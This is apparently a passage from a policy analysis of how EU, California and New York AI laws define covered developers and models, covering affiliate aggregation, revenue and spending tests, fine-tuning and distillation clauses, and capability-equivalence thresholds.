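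EU legislators did group companies for another purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. This also applies when the system and the model come from different "providers forming part of the same undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. The amendment does not affect how compute is counted, but the Commission could borrow the phrase. If the lifecycle rule covered development by any company in the provider's undertaking, nobody would need to prove on whose behalf a sister company had acted.

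### Affiliates in the state laws

SB 53 imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Because initiating training is enough, a developer that starts a run intending to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. The phrase may also cover a company that commissions a run from a contractor, since ordering the training arguably initiates it, but California has no express rule like the EU's. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar clause about anyone who "sets out to train" a frontier model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned", as quoted in a reader's comment on Zvi's *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill.

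The California text defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, including through intermediaries. It does not define control and sets no ownership percentage. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

SB 53's compute test does not mention affiliates. A person is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an affiliate continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26. Read literally, SB 53 would then apply to a model with no frontier developer to carry out the duties.

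A court could avoid that result by finding that a common parent used the computing power of both, or that the first company intended the whole run from the start. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer would be simpler, and the legislature already used those words in the revenue test. New York's amending bill, S8828, has the same gap because it follows California's wording, which includes affiliates in the revenue test but not in that definition.

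### From a spending test to a revenue test

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a "large developer", according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. According to Zvi, the bill valued compute at published cloud prices, so a developer could not lower its total by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

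The total could make a difference only for models distilled from a frontier model, which the bill covered separately. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill's main kind of frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million, so anyone who had trained one had passed the developer test. Two models that cost $60 million each added nothing to the total, because neither was a frontier model. An aggregation rule that adds up only the models a law already covers cannot catch a developer that keeps each model just outside the definition.

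In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to replace its spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. In both states, the test determines only who has the additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

The two tests cover different companies. A start-up that raises $2 billion, spends most of it on training frontier models and has $100 million in revenue was a large developer under the December text, but is not one under the March text. A developer with no revenue whose parent has $10 billion in revenue is a large developer under the March text, because the parent is an affiliate. An investor with a small stake and no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count toward the total.

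Changes in compute prices affect the compute-cost test but not the revenue test. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million. At $1.70 they cost about $95 million, and the December text would no longer have covered a model of that size, even if its developer had changed nothing. The revenue test is harder to avoid, since few companies would give up sales to get out of writing a safety framework, but it misses well-funded start-ups with little revenue. A law could cover those start-ups too by treating a developer as large if it met either test.

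A test based on one calendar year also reacts slowly. A developer whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until 2029. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would test a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, which would make it harder to drop out of coverage by shifting amounts between years.

New York has added a disclosure rule that could help officials trace affiliates. According to Morrison Foerster, large frontier developers must file a statement of their major owners every two years. For privately held companies, this means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. But a company that denies being large will not file one, and the fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees.

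### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company rather than the model the main trigger for regulation. Their sample clause covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company could not avoid coverage just by describing its purpose more modestly. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

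Under this approach, a developer would gain nothing by training a model in stages, publishing its synthetic data or stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. The rules could cover all its models, including small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047 but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also replace reports on each "new" model with reports at regular intervals and after any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Officials would then no longer have to decide when an update becomes a new model.

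SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, regulates only partly at the company level. It has a company-level test for the heavier duties, but a developer qualifies only by training a frontier model. The transparency reports also cover only frontier models, so a large developer can release a model like o1-mini without a report.

A developer could avoid a spending test, most obviously by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this. Labour law can treat closely linked companies as a single employer, and banking law groups companies under common control. Courts can also disregard a company's separate legal identity, usually because its owners have abused it. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. This is fairly convincing,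 but the sample clause doesn't mention affiliates, which would leave the question to the courts. Adding SB 53's four-word reference to affiliates would fix that.

The timing and classification of spending are harder to police. A company that spends $950 million every year never meets the test, although it spends $1.9 billion over two years. A company that buys its chips in one year may show much lower spending in the next, while it trains on them. The cost of staff who work on both research and products could be recorded under either heading. The market-price rule in the original RAISE Act would solve the chip problem, because the company would have to count the compute it used at market price, regardless of when it paid for it. Spending spread across years would need a longer measuring period, and shared staff would need rules on allocating costs.

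The larger problem is that the sample clause's $1 billion test could miss many providers of systemic-risk models. At two dollars per chip-hour, a run just above the EU's threshold costs roughly $11 million, about 1% of that amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those companies. A spending test works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one, at least where the threshold is as low as the EU's.

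### Controlled groups in tax law

Tax law has dealt with divided companies for much longer. Until 2018, US corporations paid lower tax rates on the first part of their profits, so the owners of one business could save tax by splitting it into several corporations that each used the low rates. Congress responded by making related corporations, known as a "controlled group", share a single set of rate brackets. Section 1563 of the Internal Revenue Code defines which corporations belong to a controlled group.

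A parent and its subsidiary are in the same group if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary's shares, measured by either voting power or value. The test also applies down a chain, so if a parent owns 85% of a subsidiary that owns 80% of another company, all three are in the group. If the parent owns only 79% of the first subsidiary, by both votes and value, it is outside the group, although it can still outvote all the other shareholders. Congress lowered the threshold to more than 50% for some other purposes, including a gross receipts test for deciding which businesses may use simpler accounting methods. That test is the closest tax equivalent of the $500 million test in California and New York.

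A percentage threshold is clear, but it gives companies another number to stay below. SB 53 leaves "control" undefined, so it could reach a shareholder with 45% of the votes that in practice decides what a developer trains. However, the state would have to prove that control, and a developer with several large shareholders might not know in advance whose revenue to include. AI laws could presume control above 50% of the votes and let the regulator prove it below that level. Under this test, a regulator could count the companies together without showing that anyone had separated them to avoid the law.

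## Clauses that reach models derived from covered models

A company can obtain a powerful model without paying for most of its training, either by modifying another company's model or by training a new one on that model's outputs. A derivative clause extends a law to the resulting model because it derives from a covered model. The drafter has to decide how much a company must change a model before becoming responsible for it, and whether a model trained only on another's outputs counts as a derivative.

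### The EU's one-third rule

Recital 97 of the AI Act states that general-purpose AI models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes an existing model) becomes the provider of the result. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

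The Commission made the test relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier retrains all P parameters on D₂ tokens, and the original provider used D₁ tokens, the parameters cancel out:

(6 × P × D₂) / (6 × P × D₁) = D₂ / D₁

A company that continues training the earlier example model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore become a provider after another 5 trillion. The result would be the same if the model had a tenth as many parameters.

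A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to the European Commission, providers must document their computational resources for the authorities, but its list of what they must tell downstream companies does not mention compute. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

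These fallback values discourage deliberate ignorance. A third of the compute for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 90 times the fallback for an ordinary model, so a modifier has a strong reason to find out the true figure.

The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to involve enough new data and change to matter for copyright, regulators and downstream companies. For a systemic-risk model, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change when assessing risks. The modifier of an ordinary model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the substantially modified version is one too, and the modifier has the full set of duties, including notification. The modifier can try to rebut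 the presumption, for instance by showing that it turned the model into a narrow tool.

The European Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for when a company modifying a systemic-risk model becomes a provider. Under the final rule, this modification threshold rises with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could modify that model using three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. A better rule would set the modification threshold at a third of the original model's training compute or a third of 10^25 FLOP, whichever is lower.

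The April draft also had a second condition, which the final text dropped. It applied when the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original compute and its own added up to more than 10^25 FLOP, and if it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The July guidelines explain the relative test but not why this condition was dropped.

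Without the April condition, some models can pass the threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's model of 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which meets the presumption in Article 51(2), but the addition is only 22% of the original. That is below the indicative criterion of one third, so the modifier is not a provider. This can happen whenever the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25. The Commission could reply that its criterion is only indicative and that taking a model past the systemic-risk threshold is a significant change. That argument is reasonable, but the modifier would have to work it out for itself, so restoring the April condition would be simpler.

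A third of the original model's training compute is also a high threshold for a modification. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from reasoning training that used only about 20% as much compute as its pre-training. Another company could do the same to an open model and stay well below the threshold. The European Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below it, and writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This spares many small companies from a provider's obligations, but it makes the rule a poor test of whether a model has become more dangerous.

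### Three companies that each add 30%

Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Three unrelated companies then modify it in turn, each adding 30% to the total compute used so far. The final model has used about 2.2 times the original compute (1.3³).

| Company | Compute added | Share of the version it received | Share of the first model | All additions so far, as a share of the first model | New total |
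|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| B | 1.95 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% | 69% | 8.45 × 10^24 |
| C | 2.54 × 10^24 | 30% | 51% | 120% | 1.1 × 10^25 |

If "original model" means the version each company received, no company crosses the one-third threshold, even though the final model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If it means the first model in the chain, B and C both become providers.

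The guidelines do not define the term, but the second reading fits them better because they contrast a modifier with the "original provider". Company A did not change the model enough to become a provider, so when Company B starts work, the only provider is still the company that trained the first model. It would be odd to count A's version as the original when it has no provider of its own.

Even under this reading, if each company added exactly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, each modification would use 30% of the first model's compute, and the total would reach 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with no new provider. To prevent this, the Commission would have to add up all modifications since the last version that had a provider. That would also fit the Commission's own reasoning, because the first provider can foresee three changes of 30% no better than one change of 90%.

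Adding up the compute used in successive modifications can be unfair to developers who make small changes. If two companies' modifications have together used 33% of the original compute, a university that fine-tunes the result with another 1% would become a provider. The rule would need a minimum for each developer's own contribution, perhaps 5% of the original compute, and it should count only earlier modifications that the developer knew about or could easily have discovered. The minimum should not apply to developers that coordinate their work.

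At the assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the three modifications in the table would cost about $1.7 million, $2.2 million and $2.9 million, which many companies could afford. But three unrelated companies have little reason to spend money improving a model just so that none of them has to notify the Commission. The more realistic danger is that companies do this by accident as they build on each other's open models.

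### Fine-tuned copies under SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for when a modified model counted as a new one. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a "covered model" was either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. "Covered model derivatives" included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, changed other than by fine-tuning, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

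The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of the compute used to train a parent with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one third. For a parent trained with 10^27, it would have been 3%. The fixed threshold therefore became stricter relative to the parent's compute as parents grew, whereas the EU's rule becomes looser in absolute terms. The fixed threshold seems better for very large models, since 3 × 10^25 operations is a major training run.

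The cost condition may have excluded too many derivatives. As Pistillo and Villalobos paraphrase it, the fine-tuning of a derivative also had to cost more than $10 million, which buys about 9 × 10^24 operations at two dollars per chip-hour. Read literally, the condition would have excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, including the cheap fine-tuning that can remove a model's safeguards. The drafters probably did not intend that, since they covered unmodified copies.

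A more basic gap came from making everything depend on the parent:

| Parent model | Fine-tuning by another company | Total | Covered by SB 1047's fine-tuning clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.31 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9.9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.29 × 10^26 | No |
| 9.9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.89 × 10^26 | No |

The last model has had far more training than the first, but the derivative clause does not reach it because its parent was not a covered model. A developer that wanted others to build freely on its model could have stopped training just below 10^26 for that reason alone. A drafter can close this gap by combining the derivative clause with an aggregation rule, so that a model is covered if its parent was covered or if its cumulative training compute exceeds the threshold.

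The laws that California and New York passed have the aggregation rule but not the derivative clause. If a company uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26, the result is arguably a frontier model under the 2026 text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. But the company is probably not a frontier developer, because it has itself used or planned to use no more than 1% of the computing power that the definition requires. The same wording that may let affiliates split a training run also excludes most downstream modifiers. Cooley nonetheless advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them, which is sensible while no court has interpreted the definition.

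### The distillation clause in the original RAISE Act

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Clauses about fine-tuned copies do not cover distillation, because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The student may also be much smaller and use a different design.

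New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in the text it passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included a second definition of a frontier model, which covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It is hard to say what that last phrase requires, and every clause based on capability has the same problem.

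At two dollars per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold. The floor would have spared students and hobbyists while reaching well below 10^26. The rest of the definition left several ways out:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which the student learns to match given answers. A developer could have had the teacher score the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning instead.
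- The student had to be smaller than the teacher. A company that distilled an old model into a larger new one was outside the definition, even if the new model was better.
- The teacher had to be a frontier model under the main definition, so a student of a student did not count. A developer could have distilled a frontier model into an intermediate model and then distilled that into the one it released.
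- "Compute cost" included only the "final training run". A developer could have argued that earlier stages did not count towards the $5 million.

A larger problem was that the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature included the distillation clause to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. But a company that distilled models for $6 million each would have had to make 17 of them before it had any duties.

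So the clause would mostly have affected companies that were already large developers. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* points out that developers often distil their flagship models into cheaper versions, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Covering those models would have been worthwhile, but that was not the clause's purpose. To reach a newcomer, the legislature would have had to apply some duties to anyone who distilled a frontier model above the $5 million floor.

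The bill as passed puts the $5 million figure in the definition of a distilled model. Some commentary, including Cooley's, describes it as part of the test for a large developer, which is where it was in the New York State Senate bill as introduced.

The amending law of March 2026 repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause. The recorded reasons concern matching California's law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and start-ups had urged New York to follow California's SB 53 more closely. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to replace the entire text with California's or veto the bill, and that the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated to keep some of New York's provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's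 *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes concern about a patchwork of state rules.

None of these accounts gives a separate reason for dropping distillation. New York most likely dropped the clause because it adopted California's definition nearly word for word, and that definition had no equivalent. The repeal is therefore not evidence that distillation clauses do not work. The clause could return, since the New York office that administers the Act must recommend any updates to it in annual reports starting in 2028.

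### Why the EU leaves out the teacher's compute

The July guidelines give no reason for excluding the teacher's training compute from a student's total, and the April draft did not mention the exclusion.

There are good practical reasons not to count a teacher model's full training compute toward each student distilled from it. A developer may distil dozens of students from one teacher. Under such a rule, a student with a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, would be presumed a systemic-risk model because its teacher was trained with 10^26 FLOP. The student's developer may also not know the teacher's compute, particularly if it bought the outputs from a competitor. And if the teacher is on the EU market and above the threshold, its provider already has to assess its risks.

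However, the exclusion and the rule on existing weights can treat equally capable models differently. If a developer removes half the layers of a large model and trains what is left, all of the large model's compute counts, because the new model starts from its weights. None of that compute counts if the developer instead starts from random weights and trains on the large model's outputs. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer training on outputs.

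Generating private training data with the teacher does count, and for a very large teacher this can matter. Take a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, for about 10^26 FLOP. A student with 50 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher writes G of those tokens, the student's total is:

3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^12 × G

With 1 trillion tokens from the teacher, the total is 5 × 10^24, and it reaches 10^25 only at 3.5 trillion. The guidelines therefore cover a student trained mainly on a huge teacher's private output, but not one trained on ordinary data mixed with a smaller amount of excellent teacher-written text, which also costs less.

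### Teachers that are never released

The argument that regulators already supervise the teacher fails if the teacher never goes on sale. Suppose a company trains the 10^26 FLOP teacher, keeps it internal, and sells only students with totals of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act's duties for models apply to providers who place them on the market. The students are below the threshold, and the teacher, though far above it, is apparently not on the market.

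The Commission's guidelines may cover the teacher model. They count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Training the students is an internal process, and the company could not have made the students it sells without the teacher. Recital 97 also supports this reading. It exempts some "purely internal processes" but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

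The company would reply that Article 3 defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and that using a model to train another does not supply it to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and training students looks like development. A recital cannot override either definition. The company could add that the teacher is not essential to the service, because the trained students run without it.

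The Commission's case is strongest if the company still uses the teacher model after release, for example to answer hard questions passed on by a student model or to generate data for monthly updates. It is weakest if the company used the teacher once, outside the EU, and then switched it off. In between, the outcome is hard to predict, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. The Commission could at least clarify its own position by adding distillation to its list of examples.

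The state laws handle unreleased teacher models better. A company becomes a frontier developer in California or New York by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. In New York, a large frontier developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These provisions still don't cover the student models distilled from the teacher.

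The original RAISE Act might have gone further by requiring a large developer to have a safety protocol for a finished teacher model before distillation began. It defined "deploy" to include "to use a frontier model", with an exception for training or developing that model. Using a teacher to train a different model was arguably outside the exception. The 2026 text counts only making a model available to a third party as deployment.

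### How much compute distillation saves

For years, the usual estimate was that distillation and similar techniques could cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. That figure now looks too simple. Pistillo and Villalobos, who used it around the start of 2025, drew their estimates from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

In 2025 Busbridge and colleagues at Apple published a scaling law for distillation that predicts a student model's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the quality of its teacher. They found that when a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that increases with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it usually does better to spend all the compute on training the final model directly.

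That last result matters for the EU's exclusion. Distillation generally wastes compute for a developer that has no existing teacher model and wants only one student, but it still reduces the compute that counts, so such a developer might distil only because of the law. A developer that already has a teacher, or wants many students, would distil anyway.

Savings can be much larger in the final stages of training. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compared two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation from a larger model took 1,800 chip-hours and raised its score on a mathematics competition to 74%, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised it to 68%.

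The tenfold saving applies to only a small part of the total training compute. Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for 8 billion parameters means roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning come to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of that. Replacing reinforcement learning with distillation therefore barely changes the model's cumulative training compute, but it does change how much capability the developer gets from the last few per cent. A law that divided the threshold by ten for student models would treat a saving in one stage as if it applied to the whole run.

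### Two ways to cover students

A legislature could cover every student of a covered teacher, or it could set a lower threshold for students. Pistillo and Villalobos favour a version of the latter, in which regulators would allow for a saving of up to ten times. Applied in full, that means a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for students in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The two approaches give different results in the EU:

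| Student's own total | Teacher's training compute | Cover every student of a covered teacher | Lower the threshold to 10^24 for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^21 | 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| 9 × 10^23 | 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered |

A clause that covers every model trained on a covered model's outputs goes too far. It would include a model with a billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, which costs a few thousand dollars to train and poses no obvious systemic risk. It would also reach almost any new language model, because the internet is full of AI-written text. Such a model has probably learned something from a covered model, and its developer cannot tell how much.

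A lower threshold exempts the smallest students, and nobody needs to know the teacher's compute to apply it. But it assumes the same compute saving for every student. The student in the last row learned from a teacher that was itself below the EU's threshold, so there is little reason to expect the student to match the most advanced models. The law would also still need to define a student. A cutoff of 1% teacher-written text would subject most developers to the lower threshold, while developers would avoid a 50% cutoff by stopping at 49%.

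Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. The law could presume that a student model is covered if its teacher's training compute was above the normal threshold and its own total is above a floor such as 10^24 FLOP. It should count only teacher outputs that the developer generated, bought or collected for training, and not text that happened to be on the internet. It should also follow the chain through intermediate students, which the RAISE clause did not do. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the student is well behind the most advanced models, so the law would not need to set an exact minimum share of teacher-written text.

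The rule would cover only the third student in the table, the one that most resembles avoidance. It would miss an exceptionally good student trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but any floor can exclude capable models that fall below it.

To enforce such a clause, a regulator would have to show which teacher model a developer used. If the developer bought the outputs through another company's paid service, that company's billing records would show how many tokens it sold. If the developer ran an open-weight teacher on its own chips, the evidence would be in its own files, and the regulator would need the power to demand them from a company that says its model is below the threshold.

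## Clauses that reach models of similar capability

An equivalence clause applies to models based on their performance, so it can cover distilled models, efficiently trained models and models with undeclared compute. Regulators can test how well a distilled model performs even when they cannot prove which model it was distilled from. But the law needs a way to measure performance, which is much harder than counting training operations.

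### The similar-performance test in SB 1047

Under the 16 May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, a model was covered if it met either of two tests. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, was training with enough compute that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

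Read literally, the second test concerned the performance a developer could expect from its compute, not the finished model's score. That suited a bill whose duties began before training, and it would have kept developers from escaping by deliberately failing an evaluation. But a developer that distilled a strong teacher model could have argued that the teacher's answers explained its model's performance, and that its own compute was never "sufficiently large". A court might have replied that the performance a developer can expect from a given amount of compute depends on the training method.

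The reference model was a bigger problem because, at the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to compare their plans with a hypothetical model by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

Fixing the reference year at 2024 allowed for algorithmic progress. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, the compute needed to match the reference t months after mid-2024 is:

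C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

| Date | Compute needed to match the 2024 reference | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 10^26 | $112 million |
| End of 2026 | 10^25 | $11 million |
| Mid-2029 | 10^24 | $1.1 million |
| Mid-2034 | 10^22 | $11,000 |

Nobody knows whether that rate will last ten years, but with any steady progress, the clause would eventually have covered models that a hobbyist could afford to train.

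The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, partly addressed this in section 22603(a)(2), which let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most duties. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had the exemption, and would be no more capable in general. Almost every cheap model would have qualified if 2024-level performance turned out to be harmless, and there would have been good reason to cover those models if it turned out to be dangerous.

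This is a better design than a bare equivalence clause, but it had drawbacks. The developer had to certify its claim under penalty of perjury, which is a lot to require of someone who has spent $11,000. A developer whose model beat the exempt one on even a single benchmark could not use this route and had to rule out hazardous capabilities directly.

### Why California dropped the clause

The equivalence clause was in the bill by 20 March 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that the words "in 2024" had also been left in the plain compute test by mistake. They might have limited that test to models trained in 2024. The amendments of 8 April removed them, as shown in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was then called.

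Industry groups objected mainly to the uncertainty. In a letter of 8 May, the software trade association SIIA (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups wrote that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. They also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The bill provided for a new state office to issue guidance on thresholds and benchmarks, but only by July 2026. If the bill had taken effect in January 2025, developers could have gone 18 months without guidance on which benchmarks counted.

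The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then announced a narrower definition at a public meeting. "We're not looking to cover startups", he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The California Legislature's text of 5 June deleted the equivalence clause and required a covered model to have used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics had feared the clause would catch smaller models over time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) similarly explains that, without the cost test, cheaper computing would bring in smaller companies. However, it overlooks the equivalence clause when it describes the original definition as based only on computing power.

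Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* points out that the amended bill would weaken as computing became cheaper, whereas the old text would have grown stricter over time. At $1 per chip-hour, for example, a developer could use about 1.8 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. Zvi expected little practical effect at first, because the largest models would soon cost far more than that.

Critics continued to object to the clause after it was removed from the bill. In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted an open letter from the AI Alliance, a group of AI developers and users, that complained of "undefined benchmarks".

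It was reasonable to fear that the clause would eventually catch small models, but instead of deleting it, the legislature could have added a minimum compute cost of, say, $10 million. By the table's figures, that minimum would have excluded cheaper models from about the beginning of 2027.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the standard changes as those models improve. The European Commission states in its July 2025 guidelines that it does not interpret the definition as setting a fixed level.

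Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with high-impact capabilities is a systemic-risk model even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Separately, the Commission can classify a model as one by decision under point (b). A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore becomes a systemic-risk model, without any decision, as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Its provider has the full set of duties from that moment.

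A provider whose model qualifies by capability alone may not have to notify the Commission. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which on its face includes such a model, but the Commission reads the duty more narrowly. Until it adopts further benchmarks or indicators through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), it recognises only two triggers, both based on compute: passing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities, using enough compute to meet the one-third criterion.

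A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore has duties that depend on a comparison nobody has told it to make. If it never makes the comparison, the Commission may not learn that the duties apply. Under Article 101, the Commission could later fine the provider for failing to assess risks, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence would be fairly easy to prove if the provider had published scores equal to those of the leading models, and much harder if it had published nothing.

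Few models this small are likely to qualify. If the most advanced models take 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a developer using 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to train about 55 times as efficiently to match them. The same model would come close to SB 1047's fixed standard at the end of 2026, because matching the 2024 reference would by then take only about 10^25 FLOP.

The definition does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or whether a model has to match them at every task. If it has to match the single best model at every task, hardly any other model will qualify. If matching them at one task is enough, a small model that is excellent at mathematics might qualify despite posing little risk.

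Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the moving reference itself, because they see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. The objection also applies strongly to weapons. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out, but a moving standard would eventually stop covering it. A fixed standard is better for such dangers, but it should be tied to the dangerous ability. SB 1047 tied its standard to general benchmark performance, so it would eventually have covered many harmless models.

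### Measuring "similar"

Suppose a regulator compares two models on a test with 200 questions, and both have a true accuracy of 77%. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 200) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so two equally good models could score as much as 8 points apart. A clause that covers any model scoring at least as high as the reference would miss an equally good model about half the time. The drafter needs either a margin or a much larger set of questions.

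A test is saturated when the leading models score close to the maximum. Under a fixed standard, this does little harm as long as the reference model scores well below the maximum, because the test still separates weaker models from it. Under a moving standard, the leading models all score, say, 97% or 98%, and a model that is much weaker on harder work may score as high. The law then covers too many models until the regulator replaces the test.

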